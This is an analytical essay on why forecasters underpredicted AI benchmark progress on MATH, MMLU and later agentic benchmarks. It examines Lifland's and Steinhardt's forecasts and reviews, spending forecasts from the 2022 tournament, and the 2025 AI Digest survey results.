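Lifland published his diagnosis in July 2022, three weeks after the Minerva result. He named two mistakes that applied to both MATH and MMLU, and a few more for MATH alone. After GPT-3 drew many researchers to language models, they found easy improvements, and one shared mistake was underestimating how many they would find.

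Minerva fits this explanation well. Its mathematical text was only about 5% as large as the collection Google had used to train PaLM, and its majority vote needed no training. The same system raised the GSM8K record only from 74.4% to 78.5%. PaLM had set the earlier GSM8K record with step-by-step solutions and a majority vote, while the earlier MATH record belonged to GPT-2. Researchers had already made most of the easy gains on GSM8K but almost none on MATH. A forecaster can check for easy gains in advance by finding out which known methods people have already tried on a benchmark.

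It was less obvious in 2021 that the surge of interest would produce results so soon. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists the language models that had reached the state of the art across a broad range of tasks. Three of them (GPT-2, GPT-3 and UnifiedQA) appeared between February 2019 and May 2020. The next three (Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) appeared within five months of each other, after a gap of 19 months. The contest took place near the end of that gap.

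Someone counting releases would have been misled. There had been three in the 33 months from January 2019 to September 2021, which implies about 0.8 in the nine months before the first deadline. If releases arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of three or more in that time is

1 − e^(−0.82) × (1 + 0.82 + 0.82²/2) ≈ 5%.

To expect three, a forecaster needed to know or guess that several laboratories were already training large models. News about hiring, computing purchases and company plans might have helped, but the published scores would not have.

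Participants in the 2022 tournament expressed the same doubt about easy improvements when asked how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less computing power than in 2012 for the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes one team as writing that such a rate "is often very hard to sustain" and usually reverts to the mean. Other participants expected no further gains because nobody was submitting entries to the relevant leaderboard.

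The superforecasters' medians implied a halving every 19 months. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the research group Epoch AI estimated the historical figure at nine months in an analysis published in December 2022, just after the tournament. The forecasters had therefore expected a slowdown from a rate that was itself probably too low.

Judged by the four tests for a diagnosis, Lifland's point about easy improvements identifies a missing input and suggests a method, listing the untried ideas and estimating what each would add. Steinhardt did this for his new forecast the same month. But Lifland didn't say how many points of his error came from this mistake, and without such a list later results can't easily count against his explanation, because any improvement looks easy after someone has made it.

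### How fast scores usually rise on new benchmarks

Another mistake Lifland shared with other forecasters was giving too little weight to the base rate of fast progress on new language benchmarks. He guessed that scores had often risen very quickly since researchers adopted the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but he had seen no thorough analysis of this. He cited SuperGLUE, the harder successor to the GLUE language tasks, on which a system beat the human score after about a year and a half.

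Owain Evans, an AI researcher, had suggested LAMBADA as a closer comparison. On this benchmark, a system must predict the last word of a passage, and the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. Evans thought forecasts for MATH needed a wide distribution because so few models and methods had been tried on it. He also expected jumpier progress in mathematics, since a system that masters basic algebra can suddenly attempt many more problems. He thought a score of 80% should have had a probability above 5%, although he acknowledged he was saying so after the result.

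SuperGLUE is hard to apply to MATH, because the time a system takes to reach the human score doesn't show how far it had to climb. A more useful number is the share of the remaining gap that a benchmark closes in a year, meaning the rise divided by the distance from the starting score to 100%. For LAMBADA this is

(49 − 7.3) / (100 − 7.3) ≈ 45%.

If models had closed 45% of the gap to 100% on MATH, the score would have risen from 6.9% to about 49%, almost exactly Minerva's score. This match is weak evidence for the base rate because LAMBADA is a single example that someone chose after seeing the result.

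MMLU was the most obvious comparison for MATH in the 2021 contest, since much the same group had created both benchmarks and the contest included both. The best MMLU score rose from 43.9% to 48.9% in the benchmark's first year, closing 9% of the gap to 100%. At that rate, MATH would have reached about 15% in June 2022, close to the crowd's forecast of 12.7%. Neglecting the base rate therefore explains about 96% of the crowd's miss on MATH if LAMBADA is the right comparison, but only about 7% if MMLU is.

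Newer results are a fairer test of the diagnosis, because Lifland couldn't have chosen them to fit it. Epoch AI reports scores on several benchmarks from when a forecast for 2025 was made and from when it resolved. Four of these benchmarks are scored in percentages. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, SWE-bench Verified tests whether systems can fix faults in real software, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and Cybench consists of tasks from security competitions.

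| Benchmark | Rise | Share of the gap closed | MATH score for June 2022 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, first year | 43.9% to 48.9% | 9% | 15% |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2.0% to 40.7% | 39% | 44% |
| LAMBADA, first year | 7.3% to 49% | 45% | 49% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55.0% to 80.9% | 58% | 60% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% to 72.6% | 64% | 66% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% to 82% | 72% | 74% |

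On all four of the 2025 benchmarks, more than a third of the gap closed in about a year. This supports Lifland's guess and suggests that LAMBADA wasn't an outlier. It doesn't prove that a forecaster in 2021 should have used such a high rate, because laboratories were putting far more money and effort into language models by 2025. The benchmarks also cover skills that matter for AI research, and developers had good commercial reasons to improve those skills. People are also less likely to write a forecasting question about a benchmark that everyone ignores.

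Progress on both MMLU and MATH included a long pause followed by a large jump. The MMLU record in Steinhardt's list stood for 14 months after UnifiedQA, until Gopher. The published MATH record stood for more than 15 months after the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the day before Minerva's release, MATH would have counted as evidence against fast early progress. A forecaster who expects a smooth rise will be wrong for most of such a period even if she has the average rate right.

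Steinhardt looked at a chart of many benchmarks by researchers at Dynabench, a platform for building harder tests. He thought scores often rose hugely at first and more slowly afterwards, and that the slowdown was sometimes huge too. On another benchmark in his notes, scores rose from 67% to 86% within two months and then took four months to pass 90%. A base rate of improvement from a benchmark's first year would therefore be too high for its third year.

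Progress on MATH also slowed, but not enough to make forecasts of low scores accurate. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews a prediction that AI would reach human-expert level on MATH in 2023. The best score by the end of that year was 84.3%, apparently from GPT-4 using code, compared with 90% for the Olympiad gold medallist in the original MATH paper. The prediction was therefore too optimistic, but only by about six points.

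Surveys of AI experts suggest that the base rate should be specific to language. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence reports that games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while language, including programming, advanced faster. In the contest Steinhardt commissioned, results on the image robustness benchmark also fell short of the forecast, while results on both language benchmarks exceeded theirs.

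Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022. The experts expected AI to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, but systems did both within months. So at least some researchers were still underestimating language models around the time Minerva was in the news, perhaps because they didn't connect a mathematics score to essay writing.

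The base-rate diagnosis passes more of the four tests than the one about easy improvements. It relies on an input that others can look up, it implies a method, and results from 2025 could have counted against it but didn't. Lifland didn't list the comparable benchmarks or estimate how much of his miss the diagnosis explained. The calculation above shows that someone could do both, and that the answer depends on which benchmarks they list.

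### Underestimated spending on training

Another criticism concerns forecasts of spending on computing power, an input to AI progress. The 2022 tournament asked how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2030, the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts were roughly $100 million to $180 million. The experts included specialists in nuclear, biological and other risks because too few AI specialists answered.

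Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist, criticised these forecasts in *Planned Obsolescence* in 2023. Cotra thought the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. She expected the increase in spending to bring another leap in capability, which would surprise the same people again.

The shorter-term forecasts soon proved wrong. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run had already cost about $60 million in 2023, so the superforecasters' figure was too low more than a year before the forecast date, and the experts had in effect predicted no growth.

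Spending would have to grow by only 8% to 17% a year to rise from $60 million in 2023 to between $100 million and $180 million in 2030. Epoch AI, extrapolating past trends, used a range of 34% to 91% a year, which would bring spending to between about $470 million and $5.6 billion by 2030.

Cotra's own forecast was high by the same standard. Going from $60 million to $1 billion in two years means multiplying spending by about four each year, more than twice as fast as the top of Epoch AI's range. She had also lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar run by 2025 when she revised her timelines in 2022. But her criticism of the tournament doesn't depend on her being right about 2025, because even growth at the bottom of Epoch AI's range leads to a much higher figure for 2030 than either group gave.

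The teams gave written reasons for their low forecasts. Several participants thought that the largest training runs had cost about $10 million for some years, and one team put PaLM in the same cost range as AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or suspected that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon limit such spending. One participant concluded that an older cost trend had broken, because it would have required an experiment costing at least $200 million in 2021, and GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

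Some arguments started from sound research. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Participants concluded that models would get smaller and training cheaper, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Developers could instead use the savings to train on more text. Participants considered this, but thought that suitable text was running out.

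Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. A commenter on Cotra and Piper's article found in the full report that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters on this question and then lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less. A second commenter saw this as a sign of groupthink among superforecasters. The experts may also have heard reasonable-sounding arguments about flat costs from people with better forecasting records and given those arguments too much weight.

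Hadshar reports that many forecasters simply estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest number. Someone who adds a few points to the current benchmark record makes the same kind of error. The question also counted experiments that companies never released, which Cotra expected to cost two to eight times as much as public ones. Hadshar notes that the forecasters did not highlight this possibility. The full report on the tournament lists the chance that the most expensive experiments would stay secret as an argument for lower forecasts, which makes sense only if secret experiments didn't count. If the superforecasters' $35 million covered only public experiments, Cotra's multiplier would raise it to between $70 million and $280 million. Even the lower figure is above the $60 million that Epoch AI estimated for 2023, so this mistake could account for the whole gap.

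Underestimated spending is less convincing as an explanation of low benchmark forecasts. Anyone can check the assumed growth in spending against later costs and replace it with a higher rate. But nobody has estimated how many points this mistake took off the benchmark forecasts. It can't explain much of the 2022 miss on MATH, since a model smaller than GPT-3 reached 43.4% with the right training and a majority vote among its answers. Greater size didn't produce that year's MMLU record either, since Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat Gopher, with 280 billion. Spending may matter more for forecasts several years ahead, when developers have had time to use up the cheaper improvements.

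### How far Lifland changed his forecasts

Lifland acted on his diagnosis in July 2022, after the Minerva result, by moving his median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so his revision removed 14 of the 22 years of error in his earlier forecast, or 64%.

A median of 2033 means only that he thought an earlier date and a later one equally likely, and 2025 may have been well within his range. The remaining eight-year gap therefore doesn't show that he should have moved further on the evidence he had. By comparison, the Metaculus forecast for the same event hardly moved, as one surprised reader of the first reports on Minerva pointed out.

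His view of AI in general changed less. He raised his estimate of the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, arriving by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%. His median date moved from about 2060 to about 2050.

Lifland didn't go further partly because the earlier review of Metaculus questions made him reluctant to conclude much from two benchmarks. The reader who had pressed him on this also proposed relying on how long people have generally taken to solve grand technical challenges. That suggested a median of about 35 years before any adjustment for the speed of machine learning. Lifland was open to the idea but wanted to see the data.

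He still doubted that successors to GPT-3 would reach human-level ability just by being larger, though less than before. He worried about shortages of training data and of suitable environments for AI systems to learn in, and thought there might be obstacles nobody had foreseen. But he reasoned that because one of his sceptical views had proved wrong, he should trust his other sceptical intuitions somewhat less.

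Lifland acknowledged that he had no good method for this step. He was adjusting his timelines according to how surprised he felt, without a clear model of which abilities AI still lacked or what results would show that it was close to gaining them. So he could use his diagnosis to improve his next benchmark forecast, but not to decide what a benchmark score implies about anything else. He said he was working on a better model and thought that very few people had one.

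Lifland later helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. This suggests that Lifland went from expecting too little progress in 2021 to expecting somewhat too much, although the comparison is loose because the scenario covers much more than benchmark scores.

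## Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 and his review of it

On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after the Minerva result, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and the reasoning behind them. In August 2023 he checked both against the results. Because the original reasoning was public, he couldn't improve it in hindsight without readers being able to tell.

### The MATH forecast

The best score was 50.3%, and Steinhardt estimated the coming year's gain in several ways. His research group listed improvements that could still be made to Minerva, and he guessed how many points each would add.

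| Possible improvement | Guess in points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among attempts than a majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | The right answer often appeared but lost the vote |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | Google had trained the largest Minerva on 26 billion of its 38.5 billion tokens |
| Better step-by-step solutions | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | Many researchers were working on this |
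| A general model with a better balance of size and training text | About 4, if someone built it | Chinchilla did as well as a PaLM-style model four times its size |
| A larger model | About 2, if someone built it | Size had helped before, but it was expensive |

The range in the first row is wide because there was so much room for improvement. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested a middle-sized model that made 256 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct and properly reasoned on 68% of problems or more, but the majority vote was right on only 43.4%. Choosing perfectly among the attempts would have added about 25 points.

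Steinhardt got the 4 points for a better-balanced model from Minerva's own results. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added about 7 points. If every doubling in size adds the same amount, a fourfold increase is worth

7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7 ≈ 4.5 points,

which he put at about 4.

The cautious guesses in the table add up to 22 points. Steinhardt's median forecast was a gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28, provided that Google or another large organisation tried to raise the score. A gain of 21 points would bring the score to about 71%.

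He then looked at past progress. He calculated that the record had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would take it to 85% in another year. Scores on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast:

50.3 + 0.6 × 2.9 × 12 ≈ 71%.

The two estimates agree, but that is weak support for either, because he chose the 60% by feel. A slowdown to 50% of the earlier rate would have given a forecast of 68%, and a slowdown to 75%, the figure he used for MMLU, would have given 76%. The monthly rate of about 2.7 points is also uncertain, because it comes from only two scores, nearly 16 months apart.

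Minerva's mistakes suggested room for a gain of similar size. The group estimated that about 30% of them were calculation errors, worth some 15 points and probably easy to fix. But the problems Minerva still got wrong were harder than the ones it had solved.

Steinhardt also allowed for a year with neither a new leading language model nor new work aimed at mathematics. About 1.7 leading language models had appeared each year since 2019. If releases arrive independently, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for work aimed at mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance that neither would appear. He raised this to 12% because a quiet year for one would probably be quiet for the other, and because a laboratory with a new model might not test it on MATH or might not use all of Minerva's methods.

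He combined these estimates by intuition, but the main ones can also be combined mechanically. If a gain of less than five points has a 12% probability, the overall median falls at the 43rd percentile of his estimate from the list of improvements, because (50 − 12) / 88 ≈ 43%. Interpolating linearly between that estimate's 25th percentile and its median gives a gain of 19.1 points, or a score of 69.4%.

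Steinhardt's first forecast had a median of 71%. He had listed his past underestimates as a reason to go higher, which may have raised that figure. He then saw that the Metaculus crowd's median was 74% and moved his own to 73%. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

That crowd was probably small. Metaculus lists 60 forecasters for the MATH question over its three years, and the question had been open for only 13 days when Steinhardt published.

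### The MMLU forecast

More researchers had worked on MMLU and its scores had risen more steadily, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend. The record score had risen about 1.2 points a month between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. He guessed that progress would be 75% as fast over the next year, which gives a gain of 10.8 points.

He didn't add these points to Chinchilla's record of 67.5%. Minerva had scored 75.0% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%, so a model that combined the strengths of both would gain

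(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

over all 57 subjects and reach 74.2%. He gave a 65% chance that someone would build such a model. It wasn't certain, because Minerva belonged to Google and Chinchilla to DeepMind.

Adding the trend to 74.2% gives 85%, while adding about five points for other easy improvements gives 79%. Steinhardt leaned towards 83%, then lowered his forecast to 82% to allow for an 18% chance that no new leading language model would appear. He gave a 25% chance to a score above 89%. His forecast was already close to the Metaculus crowd's, so he didn't adjust it further.

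Starting from the actual record of 67.5% instead of 74.2%, the same slowed trend leads to only 78%. Steinhardt could defend the higher starting point, since Minerva's results already existed. But past progress on MMLU had also come partly from combining known ideas, so adding the trend to a hypothetical combined model's score may count some of the same progress twice.

### The results and the other forecasts

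Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and underestimated it on MMLU, where the score of 86.4% fell at the 66th.

| Forecast from July 2022 | MATH median | Share of the gain foreseen | MMLU median | Share of the gain foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 118% | 82% | 77% |
| Metaculus | 74% | 123% | About 83% | 82% |
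| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72% | 72.5% | 26% |
| Actual score | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The Hypermind medians are the ones Steinhardt quoted in July. Hypermind's forecasters could revise their forecasts until mid-August, so the final medians may differ. The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's later comment.

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself because it expected a little more progress and his larger error was on MMLU. On median forecasts alone, the two tied, since he missed by 3.4 points on MATH and 4.4 on MMLU, while the crowd missed by 4.4 on MATH and 3.4 on MMLU.

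He thought Hypermind's final MATH forecast was better than either, because its narrower distribution gave more probability to scores near 69.6%. A forecaster can get a better forecasting score this way even if their median is further from the actual result.

Steinhardt and Hypermind's forecasters both did far better on MATH than the 2021 crowd, which had predicted 13% of the first year's gain. The Hypermind crowd improved without a published method, so much of the improvement probably came from seeing Minerva's result. MMLU is better evidence that Steinhardt's reasoning helped, because he predicted 77% of the gain there, while Hypermind's forecasters predicted 26%, down from 44% in the first year.

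Extending the past scores in a straight line gives about 85% on both MMLU and MATH. The MMLU line starts from Chinchilla's release in March 2022 and rises 1.2 points a month, and it ends closer to the result than any of the three forecasts. The MATH line ends 15 points too high. Steinhardt's allowance for a slowdown therefore made his forecast much more accurate on MATH and slightly less accurate on MMLU.

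#### Forecasts for 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt also forecast the MATH score for 2024, with a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. For the other later dates, he said the Metaculus medians were roughly what he would believe if he thought about it more. The Metaculus medians for MATH were 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025, and those for MMLU were 88% in 2024 and 93% in 2025.

The unofficial MATH record was about 91% in June 2024. Steinhardt had predicted 75% of the gain from Minerva's score to that record, and the Metaculus crowd had predicted 80% of it. The crowd also predicted about 85% of the gain on MATH by June 2025 and on MMLU by mid-2024. All of these forecasts were too low, but by much less than the 2021 crowd's forecasts of 31% accuracy on MATH for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

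Steinhardt's median for 2024 was almost the same as the AI experts' median of 80% in the 2022 tournament. The main difference was his wider upper tail, which he credited to practice at calibration.

### How much depended on GPT-4 and the rules

Both of the 2023 results came from GPT-4, so they are not independent tests. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, three and a half months before the deadline. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the previous MMLU record as 75.2%, set by Google's Flan-PaLM, so GPT-4 accounted for about 60% of the year's gain. Flan-PaLM had reached its score in October 2022, and that score was already above the Hypermind median for June 2023.

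If OpenAI had released GPT-4 in July 2023, the MMLU question would probably have resolved at 75.2%, near Steinhardt's 21st percentile. The MATH record might have stayed at Minerva's 50.3%, below his 10th percentile. He had allowed for a year without a major release, but both his medians would still have looked much too high.

Even with GPT-4 available, the MATH result depended on one paper, by Lightman and colleagues. In April 2023, Zheng, Liu and colleagues reported 53.9%, then the record, in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 each question again with its earlier answers as hints, and stopped when two answers in a row agreed. Lightman and colleagues published the 69.6% result on 31 May, a month before the deadline. If they had published in July, the year's gain would have been 3.6 points, compared with the 22.7 Steinhardt predicted.

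Some researchers didn't treat the 69.6% published by Lightman and colleagues as the record. In August 2023, Zhou, Wang and colleagues cited that paper in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* but gave the previous best as 53.9%. They may have left out the higher result because it covered only 500 problems. They reached 84.3% themselves using code, partly by asking GPT-4 to check its answers with more code.

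Choosing a different one of these scores would have changed the verdict on Steinhardt's forecast. The percentiles below, except the 41st, are linear interpolations between the points he published.

| Possible MATH result | Reason for accepting or rejecting it | Place in Steinhardt's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 53.9% | The record, if a test on 500 problems doesn't count | Below the 10th percentile |
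| 69.6% | Accepted | 41st percentile |
| 78.2% | Rejected, because training included test problems | About the 64th percentile |
| 84.3% | Published after the deadline, and used code | About the 80th percentile |

The rules made Steinhardt the judge of unclear cases on MATH, and he admitted in 2022 that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to forecast a question and also resolve it. There is little sign that having both roles helped him. The ban on training with test problems clearly excluded the 78.2% score, which would still have been near the middle of his forecast. His distribution was so wide that three of the four possible results would have looked unremarkable, so a result within it wasn't a demanding test of the forecast.

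### His review of the MATH reasoning

Steinhardt wanted to know whether he had been right for the right reasons. If he had expected better prompts to raise the score and larger models had raised it instead, he would have misunderstood the field even though his forecast was good.

His review puts the year's gain at 18 points and divides it among five causes:

4 + 5 + 2 + 8 − 1 = 18.

The 4 points are for GPT-4's better balance between size and training text, the 5 for its greater size, the 2 for its larger amount of training text and the 8 for training on worked solutions. One point is subtracted because GPT-4 had a smaller amount of specialised mathematical text than Minerva. These add up to 18 points, while the published scores differ by 19.3. The unexplained 1.3 points are within the sampling error of a test with 500 problems.

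| Source of improvement | Points guessed in 2022 | Points credited in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among attempts | 8 | 0 |
| More mathematical text | 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step solutions | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| Better-balanced general model | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | Not listed | 2 |

If 4 is used as the middle of Steinhardt's range for step-by-step solutions, his guesses add up to 23 points, compared with the 18 he later credited. The totals differ by five points because the overestimates in the first two rows are partly offset by underestimates further down. Regardless of direction, the differences in each row add up to 23 points.

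This comparison is somewhat harsh, because Steinhardt didn't expect every improvement on the list to happen. The first row also depends on the rules, which excluded the method Lightman and colleagues used to choose among attempts. That method added 8.6 points, close to his guess of 8. In 2022 he had doubted that anyone could easily build an effective checker for problems as varied as those in MATH.

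#### The largest part of the gain

Steinhardt attributed the most points to training that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had done for convenience. They had the model, which they called the generator, solve problems from MATH's training set, then trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. This made it write each step of a solution on a new line, so that people could label the steps. They wrote that this training was "not intended to teach the generator new skills".

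Steinhardt thought it had improved the score anyway. Huang and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2022 to raise a model's score on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, from 74% to 82%. His estimate of 8 points could come from that result, but 8 is also what remains of the 18 points after subtracting the other causes. He had no score for the same model without this step, so his largest estimate is also one of the least certain.

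Steinhardt had listed better step-by-step solutions in 2022, with 10 points as the upper end. But he acknowledged that he had probably been thinking about better ways to prompt a finished model rather than training one on its own successful solutions.

#### Checking the division against other scores

The sizes of the other parts are hard to verify because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, computing power or training text. Steinhardt credited 11 points to GPT-4 being a better general model, and other published scores allow a rough check of that figure. With a single attempt at each problem, Minerva scored 33.6%, and Zheng and colleagues list 42.5% for GPT-4, a difference of 8.9 points.

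The vote among many attempts added 16.7 points for Minerva. If it added as much for OpenAI's model, then OpenAI's specialised training accounts for

69.6 − 42.5 − 16.7 = 10.4 points.

Steinhardt's figure for this training is 8 − 1 = 7 points. His division is therefore plausible, though it may assign slightly too many points to the general model and too few to the specialised training.

Steinhardt omitted at least two other possible causes. OpenAI had mixed some of MATH's training problems into GPT-4's training text, which the rules allowed, while Minerva had only four examples in its prompt. Lightman and colleagues also generated 1,860 solutions to each problem, compared with 64 for the largest Minerva. The extra solutions may not have helped much, since a few dozen are often enough to show which answer is most common.

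The small numbers in the division may also be the net result of larger effects that cancel. PaLM, the general model behind Minerva, scored 8.8% before Google trained it on mathematical text. GPT-4 scored 42.5%, almost 34 points higher. One could credit those points to the better general model and subtract about 25 for the mathematical training that Minerva had and GPT-4 lacked. The net gain is still 8.9 points, but by this account general models improved by far more than Steinhardt's 11 points.

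The point he subtracted is uncertain for a related reason. He compared OpenAI's 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text with the 26 billion that Google used for the largest Minerva. OpenAI trained its model on the text twice, for a total of about 3 billion tokens, and had filtered it more strictly for problems and solutions. Steinhardt also wondered whether GPT-4 had already been trained on mathematical text before this stage. Its earlier training had included at least some, about 550 million of the 1.5 billion tokens.

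#### What he thought he had missed

Steinhardt rated his reasoning about MATH "good but not great". He had found most of the causes, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text. He had also forgotten that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI's new system, for example, had less mathematical training than the old one.

Steinhardt also wrote that most of the improvements on his list had happened, although his median had assumed only some would. As evidence, he cited a gain of 14 points, which he said he had found easy to imagine. But 14 was the 25th percentile of his original estimate. The median was 21, nearly the sum of his cautious guesses for every improvement on the list. He could have reached 21 by imagining fewer but larger improvements, so the original numbers aren't enough to determine how many he had assumed.

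### His review of the MMLU reasoning

Steinhardt predicted that MMLU scores would rise mainly because language models improved in general, with little work aimed at the benchmark. He was right, since GPT-4 set the record with five examples in its prompt and no special training for the test. He thought he had slightly underestimated how much larger models would help.

The record was set without two improvements he had expected, better step-by-step prompts and a system for looking up facts (to which he had given a 20% chance). He called the prompts a near miss because researchers already used them on other benchmarks and they would probably have raised the MMLU score. But nobody had formally published such a result, so it couldn't count.

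Steinhardt's most precise claim, a 65% chance that someone would combine the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, is also the hardest to judge. He guessed that GPT-4's training text contained a larger share of mathematics than Chinchilla's, and the MATH problems that OpenAI mixed in are some evidence for this. But OpenAI published too little about the training text to show whether GPT-4 was such a combination.

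GPT-4's developer had better information than outside forecasters like Steinhardt. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its performance on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Their predictions were accurate for most groups but too high for the easiest. They didn't report similar predictions for MATH or MMLU, and they noted that some abilities remained hard to predict. Outside forecasters had no small test models to work from and had to guess what a laboratory would release.

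### Four lessons

At the end of *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt listed four points to remember next time:

1. A new model can be better in one respect and worse in another.
2. Training data can improve as well as model size.
3. Companies may use training methods that raise scores without reporting them.
4. An improvement can be public and obvious and still go unused, because nobody has got round to it.

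The reasoning Steinhardt published in 2022 meets all four tests for a diagnosis better than any other account of these forecasts. He named particular causes and estimated their sizes, other people could repeat his steps, and the results could have shown him wrong. Some of them did. For example, he expected the mathematical text to add about five points but later scored it at −1.

The lessons are less specific. The second and third are reasons to forecast higher scores, the first and fourth are reasons to forecast lower ones, and Steinhardt didn't say how much weight to give each. Two forecasters could use them as a checklist and still reach very different numbers. The lessons would also be hard to disprove with later results, since all four are only claims that something can or may happen.

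The second lesson is the easiest to quantify. In his review, Steinhardt added two percentage points because he had wrongly assumed that a larger model would learn from the same amount of text. Making that correction in 2022 would have raised his median forecast for MATH from 73% to about 75%, further from the actual result. The correction was still sound, because his estimate had left out a real cause of progress, while other parts of the forecast happened to be too high.

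## Group forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts came from one specialist using a published method, so later forecasts by larger groups are a better guide to whether people in general had stopped underpredicting AI benchmark progress. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, invited anyone to forecast AI progress in 2025.

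### The 2025 survey

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 participants (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most heard about it through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. Epoch AI, which helped write up the results, reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Including those with no experience, about 85% of respondents had five years or less. A few were well-known forecasters, including Cotra, who finished third.

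Half of the forecasters thought that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% thought so by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, OSWorld, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One problem is to make code run faster on a graphics processor. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. The highest possible average is about 1.8.

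During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and its results sharply raised two of the starting scores. The last column below shows the gain over the scores before o3.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the gain foreseen | Share from the earlier starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% | 94% |
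| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% | 98% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% | Unchanged |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% | Unchanged |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% | 127% |

These forecasts were much better than the 2021 crowd's first-year forecasts, when the crowd predicted 13% of the actual gain on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The errors also went in both directions, since the respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

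The RE-Bench and OSWorld outcomes are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested some newer models that might have done better. OSWorld's developers keep changing its tasks, including most of them in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, so the starting score and the outcome come from somewhat different tests. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, which means forecasters had predicted 74% of the gain rather than 85%.

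### Forecasts before and after o3

The combined FrontierMath forecast was very close to the outcome because it pooled forecasts made before o3, which were too low, with forecasts made after o3, which were too high. Epoch AI puts the earlier median about 30 percentage points below the outcome and the later median about 10 points above it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. Binksmith and colleagues add that o3 beat the earlier group's end-of-2025 forecast before the end of 2024.

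Starting from 2%, the people who answered before o3 foresaw about

(11 − 2) / (40.7 − 2) ≈ 23%

of the gain. That is between the 2021 crowd's first-year results on MATH and MMLU. Those who answered later started from 24% and predicted about 160% of the remaining gain. The combined median landed near the outcome because the survey happened to be open on both sides of the announcement. If it had closed in mid-December, the FrontierMath forecast would have been another large underprediction.

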